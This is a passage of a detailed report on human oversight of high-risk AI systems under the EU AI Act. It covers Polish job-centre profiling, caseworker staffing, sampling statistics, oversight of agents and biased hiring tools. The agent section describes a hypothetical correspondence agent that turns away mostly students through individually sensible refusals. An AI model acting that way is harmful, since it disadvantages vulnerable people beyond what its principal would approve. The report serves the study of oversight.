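The gap matters most for temporary and outsourced staff, because an employer can let their contracts run out. Levitina (2024) argues more generally in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that neither law adequately covers the quality of oversight or the overseer's place in an organisation's governance. Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states add protection by adopting rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. A deployer can also write the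 same protection into its contracts or staff rules.

### Why Polish job centres rarely changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It was a simple points scheme, but its users were in much the same position as the caseworkers in the benefits office. The system calculated a profile from the answers to 24 questions, eight already on file and 16 entered by a counsellor after an interview. About a third of people were put in the third profile, which shut them out of most programmes. They could not appeal, so the counsellor's power to change the profile was an important safeguard.

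*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. Many counsellors knew how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, so the low rate of changes does not mean that counsellors were happy with the system.

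The counsellors had the formal power and technical access to override the system, but several things made this difficult in practice. A counsellor who changed a profile was supposed to type in a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up, and staff lacked clear guidelines on when to override.

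The counsellors also had very little time. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. One understaffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, or seven to eight hours of interviews without a break.

Counsellors found other ways to influence the result. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) concludes that staff were critical of the algorithm but often worked around it instead of openly correcting it. Their earlier article gives examples. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the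 score.

So the 0.58% figure understates how much the counsellors influenced the outcome. But with the workarounds, unlike with open overrides, the unemployed could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the ministry could not learn from the records that its list lacked an important option.

*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, notes that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on such systems. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shape how front-line staff oversee them. A course on automation bias would have done little to help a counsellor whose manager had forbidden overrides.

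Requiring overseers to record their reasons for overriding also has a drawback. In Poland, staff had to justify only changes, so accepting the score was always less work. A benefits office needs the reasons to find faults in its system, but it can make them quick to enter, with a short list of options and one line for comments. It can also ask caseworkers to explain a random sample of the proposals they accept, so that agreeing with the system is not always easier.

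The Polish government abolished the system by December 2019 after losing in the Constitutional Court on different grounds. The Court objected that the government, not parliament, had decided what data the system could use.

### Time and staff

Support is whatever an overseer needs from her organisation to use her competence and authority. It includes time, enough colleagues, information, working tools, technical help and backing from management. Time is the easiest to calculate.

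Suppose the benefits system produces 400 proposals a day, and a caseworker needs six minutes to check one properly. That makes 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours of work a day, which is five full-time reviewers on eight-hour days. If the office assigns only two, they have 2.4 minutes for each proposal. Even five is too few under more realistic assumptions:

| Assumptions | Hours of checking a day | Reviewers needed |
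|---|---|---|
| Six minutes per proposal, eight hours of checking per reviewer | 40 | 5 |
| Six hours of checking per reviewer, to leave time for breaks, meetings and training | 40 | 7 |
| The same six hours, with 15% of reviewers away on an average day | 40 | 8 |
| The same six hours and absences, with one proposal in ten taking 30 minutes | 56 | 11 |

The six-minute figure is invented, and a real office should time its caseworkers on closed files. The EDPS notes that the time needed depends on the task. Confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. In the benefits office, checking a sum is quicker than deciding whether two people who share a flat form one household.

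Proper checking reduces the time the system saves but need not eliminate it. If caseworkers took 15 minutes to decide each application by hand, a day's 400 applications took 100 hours. If checking takes six minutes per application, the office still saves 60 hours a day. If the office plans to save 90 hours, its overseers have only a minute and a half per application.

A daily target can discourage overrides even if nobody forbids them. A caseworker who must finish 80 files in eight hours has six minutes for each. If an override takes her 20 minutes, she falls 14 minutes behind, and after five she is more than an hour behind. She can catch up only by skimming other files. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during oversight work, and compulsory breaks after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

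The AI Act does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. A regulator would have to decide whether overseers had the "necessary" support for the oversight this system requires, and allowing 20 seconds per question in an interview would be hard to defend. An office that cannot check every proposal may organise oversight differently if the risks allow it, but otherwise it should use the system for fewer decisions.

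### Information, tools and technical help

Even a caseworker with plenty of time needs the applicant's documents, the income figure used in the proposal, and an override function that is easy to find. The EDPS recommends testing the interface with the people who will use it. It also suggests hiding sensitive data that reviewers do not strictly need. This protects applicants' privacy, but the office has to avoid hiding facts that would reveal a mistake. An applicant's disability, for example, is sensitive information but may also entitle her to a larger allowance.

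Technical help means having someone to ask when a proposal looks odd but the caseworker cannot tell why. In the benefits office that could be the analyst, who also needs a contact at the provider. If nobody answers until the following week, caseworkers will stop asking.

Support for overseers can only partly make up for a poor system. According to the checklist, frequent human intervention is a sign that the system is badly designed or unsuitable for its use, and such a system should not go into operation until the risks have been dealt with. If caseworkers have to correct a third of the system's proposals, the office should demand a better system from the provider before it hires more reviewers.

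### Backing from management

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how management can undermine overseers who have formal power. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent many of them debt notices when the figures differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override the system. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without a proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

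Staff may also put their organisation's interests first without any such targets. The EDPS describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, that included experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. So if a benefits office praises its staff for keeping spending down, they may use their authority mostly to reduce awards.

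Management can support overseers by making clear that a justified override is good work and that they will not be penalised for a reasonable one that turns out to be wrong. The EDPS suggests training top managers in oversight too, and giving them figures such as the error detection rate and the number of overrides. Managers should not make the number of overrides a target, because caseworkers could meet it by changing correct amounts.

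### Does the overseer just take the blame?

Critics of human oversight object that an overseer without real power does nothing for applicants and only gives the organisation someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

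In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time. The EDPS recounts that they also found Uber's system did not do enough to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She had the power to brake, so this is not purely a case of blame without power. But Uber had given her a job with almost nothing to do for long periods, and people are bad at staying alert in such conditions.

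The objection is stronger for a caseworker who has two minutes per file and a manager who dislikes overrides. If she signs a wrongful refusal, her name goes on the file with no record of her workload.

Article 26(2) partly answers the objection by placing the duty on the deployer. If the caseworker lacked the authority or the time to check the file, the office broke the law. The AI Act places no corresponding duty on her as an employee. This does not protect her from her employer's disciplinary rules or from national civil and criminal law, and it helps only if someone investigates her working conditions. The office should therefore let overseers record when they lacked enough time or information to check a file. A caseworker should use that option, since the AI Act does not give her a right to refuse the role.

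The EDPS recommends looking for the causes of a failure in the whole organisation. If a controller misses an alert, investigators should ask why the controller failed to act and also why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle. Individuals can still be at fault. A caseworker who had enough time but approved a hundred files without reading them bears some responsibility, because she could have found and corrected the errors.

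The objection is a good reason not to appoint overseers in name only, though it does not show that organisations should do without them. When staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume the system is making the decisions and arrange effective oversight of it. If a benefits office cannot give its caseworkers real power over the result, it should tell applicants that the decision is automated. Where the GDPR requires it, the office must also give applicants access to someone who can change the decision.

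## When oversight must happen: continuously, case by case or after a trigger

The AI Act has no single rule on when oversight must happen. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system whenever it is in use. The deployer must monitor the system, and must report or stop using it after certain events. Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm every result before acting on it.

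### What the Act says about timing

Under Article 14(1), people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". If the benefits system runs overnight and sends its letters at six in the morning, but the only person who can stop it starts work at nine, nobody can oversee it effectively when it matters most. But the clause doesn't require anyone to watch the system all the time. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. Recital 73 supports this reading because it calls for systems that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which leaves much of the timing to her judgement.

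The two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5) is stricter. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the operator must wait until two people have confirmed the match before acting. To limit the burden, Recital 73 allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. If EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, it does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

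The special rule in Article 14(5) suggests that other high-risk systems do not need a person to confirm every output. If Article 14 already required that for all of them, paragraph 5 would only have had to add a second person. Instead, it introduces the confirmation itself, "in addition" to the general measures. So the AI Act probably does not require case-by-case review in a benefits office, although data protection law or national benefits law may.

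Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, and sets out what must follow from what it notices:

| What the deployer notices | What it must do | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Information relevant to the provider's own monitoring | Inform the provider | No deadline stated |
| Reason to think the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions | Inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and suspend use | Without undue delay |
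| A serious incident | Inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |

For the second trigger, the Act requires only "reason to consider", not proof. An office that waits for the provider to confirm a fault before suspending the system has probably waited too long. One wrong amount is unlikely to be enough, but a dozen with the same cause could be. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a system that refused applicants because of their ethnic origin could cause one without injuring anybody. The Act does not expressly require suspension after a serious incident, but one will usually give the deployer reason to suspect a continuing risk, in which case the deployer must suspend the system.

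The provider also has duties after the sale. Article 9 requires it to manage risks throughout the system's life. Under Article 72 it must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance, some of which may come from deployers. This helps providers correct faults in time, especially in systems that keep learning after they reach the market, according to Recital 155 in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, and sooner for a death, in the text adopted in 2024. The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

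In *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, Enqvist (2023) found that the Commission's original proposal left gaps in what must be overseen, when and by whom. She also warned against relying too much on providers to secure the means of oversight. The final Act partly answers this criticism by requiring deployers to choose suitable overseers, but deployers still monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the provider's instructions cover monitoring the system's uptime but not its refusal rates, the benefits office could follow them exactly and still miss a serious fault.

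### Reviewing every case before it takes effect

The Spanish agency, AESIA, usually recommends case-by-case review for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases. It prefers this to letting the system act and having a person reverse mistakes later, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to undo. In its family aid example, an official validates every award because the system only makes proposals, so no immediate action is needed, and because the decision matters a great deal to the family. The agency also wants the system to record both its proposal and the official's final decision.

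This is good advice for refusals. A family that wrongly loses its housing support may fall behind on rent long before an appeal succeeds, so a check after the letter has gone out comes too late. The advice is harder to follow when there are many decisions, and the same guide concedes that human intervention in every decision is often "not possible or desirable". As calculated earlier, an office with 400 proposals a day may need eleven reviewers to check them properly. If it has only two, they will still sign all 400, but most without a proper check.

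Expert decision-makers have a similar problem. *Judges-in-the-loop?*, an article about courts that use high-risk decision support, concludes that overseeing the system is too big a task to leave only to the judges who review each output and decide whether to follow it. A judge sees only the cases on her own list, so she may miss a fault that shows only across the whole court's cases.

The legal scholar Melanie Fink sees a risk that more intensive human oversight goes together with weaker safeguards elsewhere, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which summarises her analysis of Article 14. Under case-by-case review, for example, a provider might put less effort into reducing errors because a caseworker has to sign every decision anyway. Fink also warns, much as Elish does, that the overseer can become a "liability sponge".

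### Monitoring with the power to step in

Baum and Laux argue that well-prepared monitoring may protect people better than nominal review of each case. Someone who has to click "approve" 400 times a day is part of the decision process, but her clicks don't reduce risk unless she exercises judgement. They define an overseer as someone who has prepared for the task, can follow the system consciously and can step in when necessary. She doesn't have to take part in every decision.

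The argument is conceptual and isn't based on a trial of the two arrangements. It also compares good monitoring with bad review, and an office that reviewed carefully but monitored carelessly could easily get the opposite result. The AI Act also separates deciding from overseeing less sharply than Baum and Laux do. Article 14(5) treats a compulsory confirmation as an oversight measure, and Article 14(4)(b) refers to people who make decisions on the system's advice. Their distinction is still useful in practice because a caseworker who signs every decision has a stake in those decisions, so someone else should look at the totals.

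Baum and Laux disagree with the Spanish agency less than they seem to. The agency mainly objects to intervention after the harm, and Baum and Laux also care most about whether a person can act before an output takes effect, however long that takes. If the benefits office holds all its letters until Friday and an overseer can pull any of them out, she can still prevent a wrongful refusal without signing each letter. If the letters go out at once and she reads the logs on Friday, she can only improve next week's decisions and try to repair this week's.

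People's attention fades during long periods of passive monitoring, as in the crash of Uber's test car. Continuous monitoring should therefore mean that software collects the figures continuously and people examine them at fixed times or after an alert. Gaube and colleagues' template for planning oversight allows for continuous monitoring, scheduled monitoring, and monitoring that depends on some other event.

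How often to check a system depends partly on how easily a fault can be told apart from chance variation. Suppose the benefits system normally refuses 30% of its 400 daily applications, or 120 a day. Chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about nine. A fault that wrongly turns another 2% of applications into refusals adds only eight a day, so the analyst can't reliably spot it on a daily chart. Over 20 working days, the fault adds 160 refusals to an expected 2,400, which stands out because chance typically moves that total by only about 41 either way. (Real figures also vary with the season and the economy, which makes the fault harder to detect.) Monthly totals can therefore reveal a fault that nobody sees in single files, but only after 160 households have been wrongly refused.

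### Waiting for a trigger

An office can save a lot of work by acting only after a trigger, such as a refusal rate crossing a threshold, a complaint from an applicant, a new version from the provider or a change to the tax authority's forms. Some triggers are essential, including those in Article 26(5).

Oversight that relies only on triggers misses faults that produce no signal. An alert finds only the kind of fault that somebody thought of when setting it up. If the system underpays students by €15 a month, few will know the correct amount, so few will complain. The refusal rate won't change either, because they all still receive something.

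More sensitive alerts produce more false alarms. If an alert goes off whenever a daily figure is more than two standard deviations from normal, chance alone will set it off on roughly one day in 20. An office that follows 20 such figures, one for each group of applicants, will get about one false alarm a day, and its staff will soon stop investigating alerts carefully.

### How many files a random sample needs

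Random checks can find faults that set off no alert, because they don't depend on anyone's guess about where the fault lies. If a fault affects a share *p* of outputs, and a reviewer who sees an affected file recognises the fault with probability *q*, the chance that she finds it at least once in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − p·q)ⁿ

If she always recognises it (*q* = 1), the results are:

| Share of outputs affected | 50 checks | 150 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
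|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | over 99% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 26% | 1,497 |

Fifty checks therefore miss a fault that affects 2% of files more than a third of the time, while 150 miss it about one time in 20. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of the affected files, her chance of finding the fault with 150 checks falls to 84%, and she needs 249 checks to get back to 95%. A larger sample doesn't help if she can't recognise the fault, for example because she doesn't know that student grants no longer count as income.

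A reviewer can also find a wrong file without discovering a new fault. If the system ordinarily gets 5% of proposals wrong, 150 checks will turn up seven or eight errors anyway. A new fault affecting 2% of proposals raises that to ten or eleven, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Recording causes helps here too, because the reviewer learns more from three files with the same misread grant than from three extra errors in a total.

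The pace of the checks matters as much as their number. A 2% fault affects eight of the 400 proposals each day. An office that checks 50 files a day completes 150 checks in three days, during which the system produces 24 wrong proposals. An office that checks 50 a week needs three weeks, during which the system produces 120. Even the faster office checks only one file in eight, so on average it corrects one of the eight wrong proposals each day. Sampling can reveal faults in the system, but it leaves most of the affected applicants unprotected until the office acts on what it has found.

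An office can find a fault with fewer checks if it suspects where the fault lies. Suppose the fault affects only students, who make up 4% of applicants, and makes half of their proposals wrong. That is again 2% of all outputs, but five random checks among student files have a 97% chance of including a wrong one. It makes sense to check extra files from groups that the instructions for use describe as difficult, as long as the office keeps some purely random checks for faults that nobody expects.

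This suggests that the benefits office should choose the timing for each kind of harm. Caseworkers should review refusals and steep cuts before the office sends the letters. Where the law allows it, the office could pay routine awards without individual review and check a sample instead, although AESIA would have an official validate these awards too. The analyst should look at error causes weekly and at totals monthly. A new version of the system or a change in the law should prompt extra checks immediately.

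### One system from purchase to retirement

Oversight work changes over the life of a system. In the table, "must" marks a duty under the AI Act once it applies, and everything else is good practice.

| Stage | Provider | Benefits office | Overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Must supply instructions that set out limits and oversight measures | Must check that the system is in the EU database; agrees on error figures and notice of updates | Try the system on closed files |
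| Launch | Helps with set-up and questions | Must assign suitable overseers and tell applicants about the system | Review every proposal for the first weeks |
| Normal use | Must collect and analyse performance data | Must monitor the system and keep its logs | Review refusals, sample awards, follow the totals |
| Update or new law | Must reassess the risks; explains what changed | Arranges training and updates its procedures | Run old files through the new version; return to full review for a time |
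| Suspected fault | Must investigate risks and correct non-compliance | Must inform the provider and authority and suspend use if there may be a risk | Decide by hand and trace affected files |
| Retirement | Hands over the records the office needs | Must keep logs for the required period | Finish open cases and help with appeals |

The registration check applies because the office is a public authority. If the system is missing from the database, the office must not use it and must tell the provider or distributor. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* points out that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real, so an office that buys in 2026 should state in the contract who can stop the system, how quickly the provider must answer a report and how much warning the provider must give before an update. AESIA also expects the deployer to run acceptance tests before using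 the system, and to have a plan for keeping the service going if someone switches the system off.

Suppose that two years later, a Monday update makes the system start counting student grants as income. By Wednesday evening, a caseworker has found two student files in her sample that are wrong for the same reason. The analyst pulls all 48 student proposals since Monday from the logs and finds that 24 are wrong. The office now has reason to suspect a fault that will keep harming students even though staff follow the instructions. If that amounts to a risk to fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires the office to suspend the system and report.

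Until the provider has traced the fault, suspending the system for everyone is safer than suspending it for students only. A partial suspension would keep the service running for everyone else, and it seems proportionate if the fault affects only students. But the Act requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system", and on Wednesday evening nobody knows whether the update has also changed how the system reads other income. The office must also reopen the files it has already decided, because suspending the system doesn't correct letters that have gone out.

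The office has to decide how long to keep the logs that make this possible. Article 26 requires a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If housing support runs for a year and the office deletes its logs after six months, it can't trace a fault discovered when the awards come up for renewal. But data protection law favours a shorter period, because the logs contain personal data. Since faults can be discovered late, retiring a system doesn't end the work on the decisions it helped to make. Someone in the office must still be able to explain a refusal from the system's last week.

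### Agents that act too fast for review

An AI agent plans a task, breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools such as email and databases. Suppose the benefits office uses an agent to request missing documents, check registers, answer questions and close files when applicants don't reply. If it handles 400 applications a day and takes 40 actions on each, that makes 16,000 actions. Checking each one for ten seconds would take more than 44 hours of staff time a day and cancel much of the agent's benefit. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for such systems.

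Reviewing single actions can also miss the harm. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose agent manages her correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. But most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would have objected to the pattern, though not to any one refusal. Similarly, if the benefits agent closed every file after 14 days without a reply, the people who lost their claims would often be those who struggle with official letters.

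Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge set limits before the agent starts, inspect what it did afterwards and revise the limits for the next round. For the benefits agent, the limits would have four parts:

- **Purposes:** complete the files, and give this priority over closing them quickly.
- **Boundaries:** the agent may request documents and read the income register, but may not refuse an application or contact an employer.
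- **Considerations:** an applicant who doesn't reply may be ill, homeless or unable to read the letter.
- **Escalation triggers:** hand the file to a caseworker when documents contradict each other, when someone mentions an eviction, or when closures in one group start to rise.

The last part involves people again while the agent is working. *AI Agents Under EU Law* likewise calls for confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits that the deployer can adjust. To avoid a bottleneck, the software should identify which steps depend on an action awaiting approval and continue with the others. For example, the agent could keep collecting documents for other applicants while a caseworker considers whether to close one file.

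Baum and colleagues argue that this arrangement can fit Article 14. The provider would build an agent that people can limit, inspect and correct, and the deployer would set the limits as part of its duties under Article 26. That is plausible as long as the limits come on top of the power to intervene, because Article 14(4)(d) and (e) still call for someone who can override the agent and stop it during use. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing detailed limits for an agent could count as a substantial modification, which would make the deployer a provider.

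They also acknowledge that a well-kept set of limits and inspection reports can create an illusion of control. An office might file a report every month without changing anything the agent does. Limits, like triggers, can also miss problems that nobody foresaw. The office should therefore inspect a random sample of finished cases from beginning to end, as well as those the agent escalated.

The proposal is a philosophical account that has not been tested in a trial. It covers one person in charge of one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say it would need further work before it applied to institutions, which most deployers are. They also think that current agents do not meet its conditions. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on those conditions, organisations should delay using the agent until it can meet them. A benefits office could follow that advice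 and still use an agent for actions that are easy to undo, such as requesting a missing payslip, while caseworkers decide whether to close a file.

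## Oversight of hiring and personnel systems

A recruiter who rejects an applicant never learns how that person would have done the job, so the decision can't be checked the way a caseworker can recalculate a housing allowance. Discrimination is also hard to see in a single application, because it usually shows only when someone compares selection rates across groups. An employer that chooses overseers only for their skill in judging applicants can therefore miss discrimination, one of the most serious faults a hiring system can have.

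### Which personnel systems are high-risk

Point 4 of Annex III lists two groups of employment systems. Point 4(a) covers systems for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", such as those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems used on people who already work for the organisation, including those that decide on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor or evaluate their performance.

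| What the system does | High-risk under point 4? |
|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for a vacancy | Yes, under (a) |
| Chooses who sees a job advertisement | Yes, under (a) |
| Suggests whom to promote or dismiss | Yes, under (b) |
| Gives the best shifts to the fastest workers | Yes, under (b) |
| Assigns shifts only by availability | Probably not |
| Corrects the spelling in a job advertisement | No |

The exemption in Article 6(3) for systems without a significant risk rarely covers ranking tools, because it does not apply to profiling, the automated processing of personal data to assess things like a person's performance at work. The Act goes further with systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, banning them except for medical or safety reasons.

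### What employers must tell workers and applicants

An employer that uses a high-risk personnel system is its deployer and has all the duties in Article 26, including assigning suitable overseers and keeping logs. Article 26(7) also requires the employer to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers, before using the system, that the workers will be subject to it. The employer must follow any procedures for informing workers set by EU or national law.

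This duty requires the employer to inform workers, not to negotiate with them or obtain their consent. It doesn't expressly require the employer to name the overseers or describe their training. A sensible notice would still include a contact, because a worker can do little with the knowledge that a system rates her performance if she doesn't know who can correct the rating.

Outside applicants are not yet workers, so Article 26(7) does not clearly cover them. Article 26(11) fills the gap by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

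### What each person can see in a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a logistics company with 900 employees at one site in Germany hires ten warehouse supervisors a year. Each vacancy attracts 60 applicants. A tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the six CVs at the top. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divide this kind of process into five stages:

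1. Parsing: the software extracts job titles, dates and skills from each CV.
2. Representation: it turns the CV and the job description into lists of numbers, called vectors.
3. Scoring: it measures how similar the two vectors are, or asks a language model to rate the match.
4. Shortlisting: it sorts the applicants by score.
5. Decision: HR staff choose whom to invite or hire.

A common measure for the third stage is cosine similarity. For a CV vector *a* and a job vector *b* it is

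a·b / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It measures how closely a CV resembles the job description, not how well the applicant would do the job. An applicant who describes the right experience in unusual words can therefore rank near the bottom.

The company could choose its overseers from four kinds of staff:

| Possible overseer | Can see | Cannot see from their own work |
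|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Whether a shortlisted applicant meets the requirements, and whether the software misread the CV | The 54 CVs below the line, or a pattern across vacancies |
| Hiring manager | What the job takes, and how earlier recruits turned out | Most applicants, and other departments' vacancies |
| HR analyst | Shortlisting and override rates for each group over the year | Whether a particular applicant deserved a low score |
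| Data specialist | Parsing errors, and shifts in scores after an update | Which requirements are essential to the job |

Suppose 20 of the 60 applicants for each vacancy trained abroad. If the tool treated them like everyone else, each shortlist of six would include about two of them. If the recruiter sees a shortlist with only one, even an alert recruiter has no reason to worry, because chance alone would produce one or none about a third of the time.

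After ten vacancies, the analyst counts ten foreign-trained applicants on the shortlists, when she would expect about 20. The tool has shortlisted 5% of foreign-trained applicants and 12.5% of the others. A total this low would occur by chance less than one time in 200.

The totals don't prove that the ranking is unfair, because applicants who trained abroad may be less likely to hold a required safety certificate. The recruiter knows that the certificate is essential, and the analyst can count who has it. If 60% of each group have it, a difference in who is certified doesn't explain the gap. The data specialist might then discover that the software fails to recognise foreign certificates, which none of the three could have worked out alone.

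The analyst also needs to know who belongs to which group. Employers usually know applicants' ages and where they trained, but often not their ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts collecting it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites work by Raghavan and colleagues showing that a tool can disadvantage a group even without using a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin, and that vendors often fail to back up their claims about reducing bias. The company can test the tool without real applicants' data by submitting pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the name or the place of training and comparing the scores.

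### The applicants nobody reviews

Of the 600 people who apply each year, 540 never reach the recruiter's screen. She can override the ranking of the other 60, but doing so carefully doesn't help the 540 she never sees.

In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to Kyra Wilson, a researcher quoted in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). How much this protects applicants depends on the quality of the review. A recruiter who selects everyone ranked below sixth and clicks "reject" has taken part in the process without assessing any of them. If the ranking in effect decides who is rejected, it may also count as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the credit score did in the SCHUFA case. Nobody at the company could then give a rejected applicant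 an explanation beyond the score.

The company could have someone read all 60 CVs for each vacancy, which would take five hours at five minutes each. That may well be worthwhile for a supervisor's job. If it isn't, the recruiter could receive eight CVs instead of six, in mixed order and without scores, with two drawn at random from those ranked below the cutoff. Over a year, she would judge 20 low-ranked applicants without knowing their rank.

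If she would have invited five of the 20, the true share of good applicants below the line could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, because the sample is small. Even 9% of 540 is almost 50 people a year whom the tool wrongly hid from her. The sample can also reveal a fault that the analyst's group figures would not show, such as the software scrambling every two-column CV.

This check compares the tool with the recruiter's judgement, which can also be wrong. To find out whether low-ranked applicants do well in the job, the company would have to hire some of them. Most employers will have job performance figures only for people the tool ranked highly, so they can't tell from those figures how many good applicants it ranked low.

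### People follow biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a racially biased hiring tool. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 of them. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to invite. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four were about equally qualified. The researchers included an unqualified fifth candidate to help disguise the purpose of the study and identify participants who weren't paying attention.

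Participants first chose without AI. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias imitated what the team had measured in real language models. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
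|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

When the tool's bias was moderate, people who showed no racial preference on their own matched its preference almost exactly. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates cut the chance of favouring white candidates for a high-status job by 44.6 percentage points. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand, like those in some workplace bias training, made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

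Because the four candidates in the study were equally qualified, participants could follow the tool without choosing a weaker one. They might have resisted a recommendation to reject a clearly better candidate. Each participant also saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. Like the recruiter with one shortlist, they could defend every choice and still pass on a bias that is visible only in the totals.

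Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately spot and correct such bias. That conclusion is fair for people who review one shortlist at a time, but the experiment did not test an analyst with a year's figures.

### Professionals ignore good advice as well as bad

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a Joint Research Centre study, found that HR and lending professionals followed fair recommendations no more often than unfair ones. To create realistic applicants, the researchers had members of the public in Italy and Germany do as many sums as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained two AI systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" system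 could use gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" system could not use either.

The team then asked 706 HR professionals to choose the better applicant in each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how many sums one of the applicants they chose had done. Some professionals had no AI, some had the fair system and some had the generic one. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Separately, 705 banking professionals did a similar exercise with loans.

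The longer account by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives the HR results:

| System | Average sums by the applicants HR professionals chose | Average if they had followed the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than if they had chosen at random. With AI they hardly improved, because HR and banking staff alike chose the applicant with the higher grade only about 55% of the time even when the system strongly preferred one. (The systems' own advantage may be overstated, since the team did not test them on separate data.)

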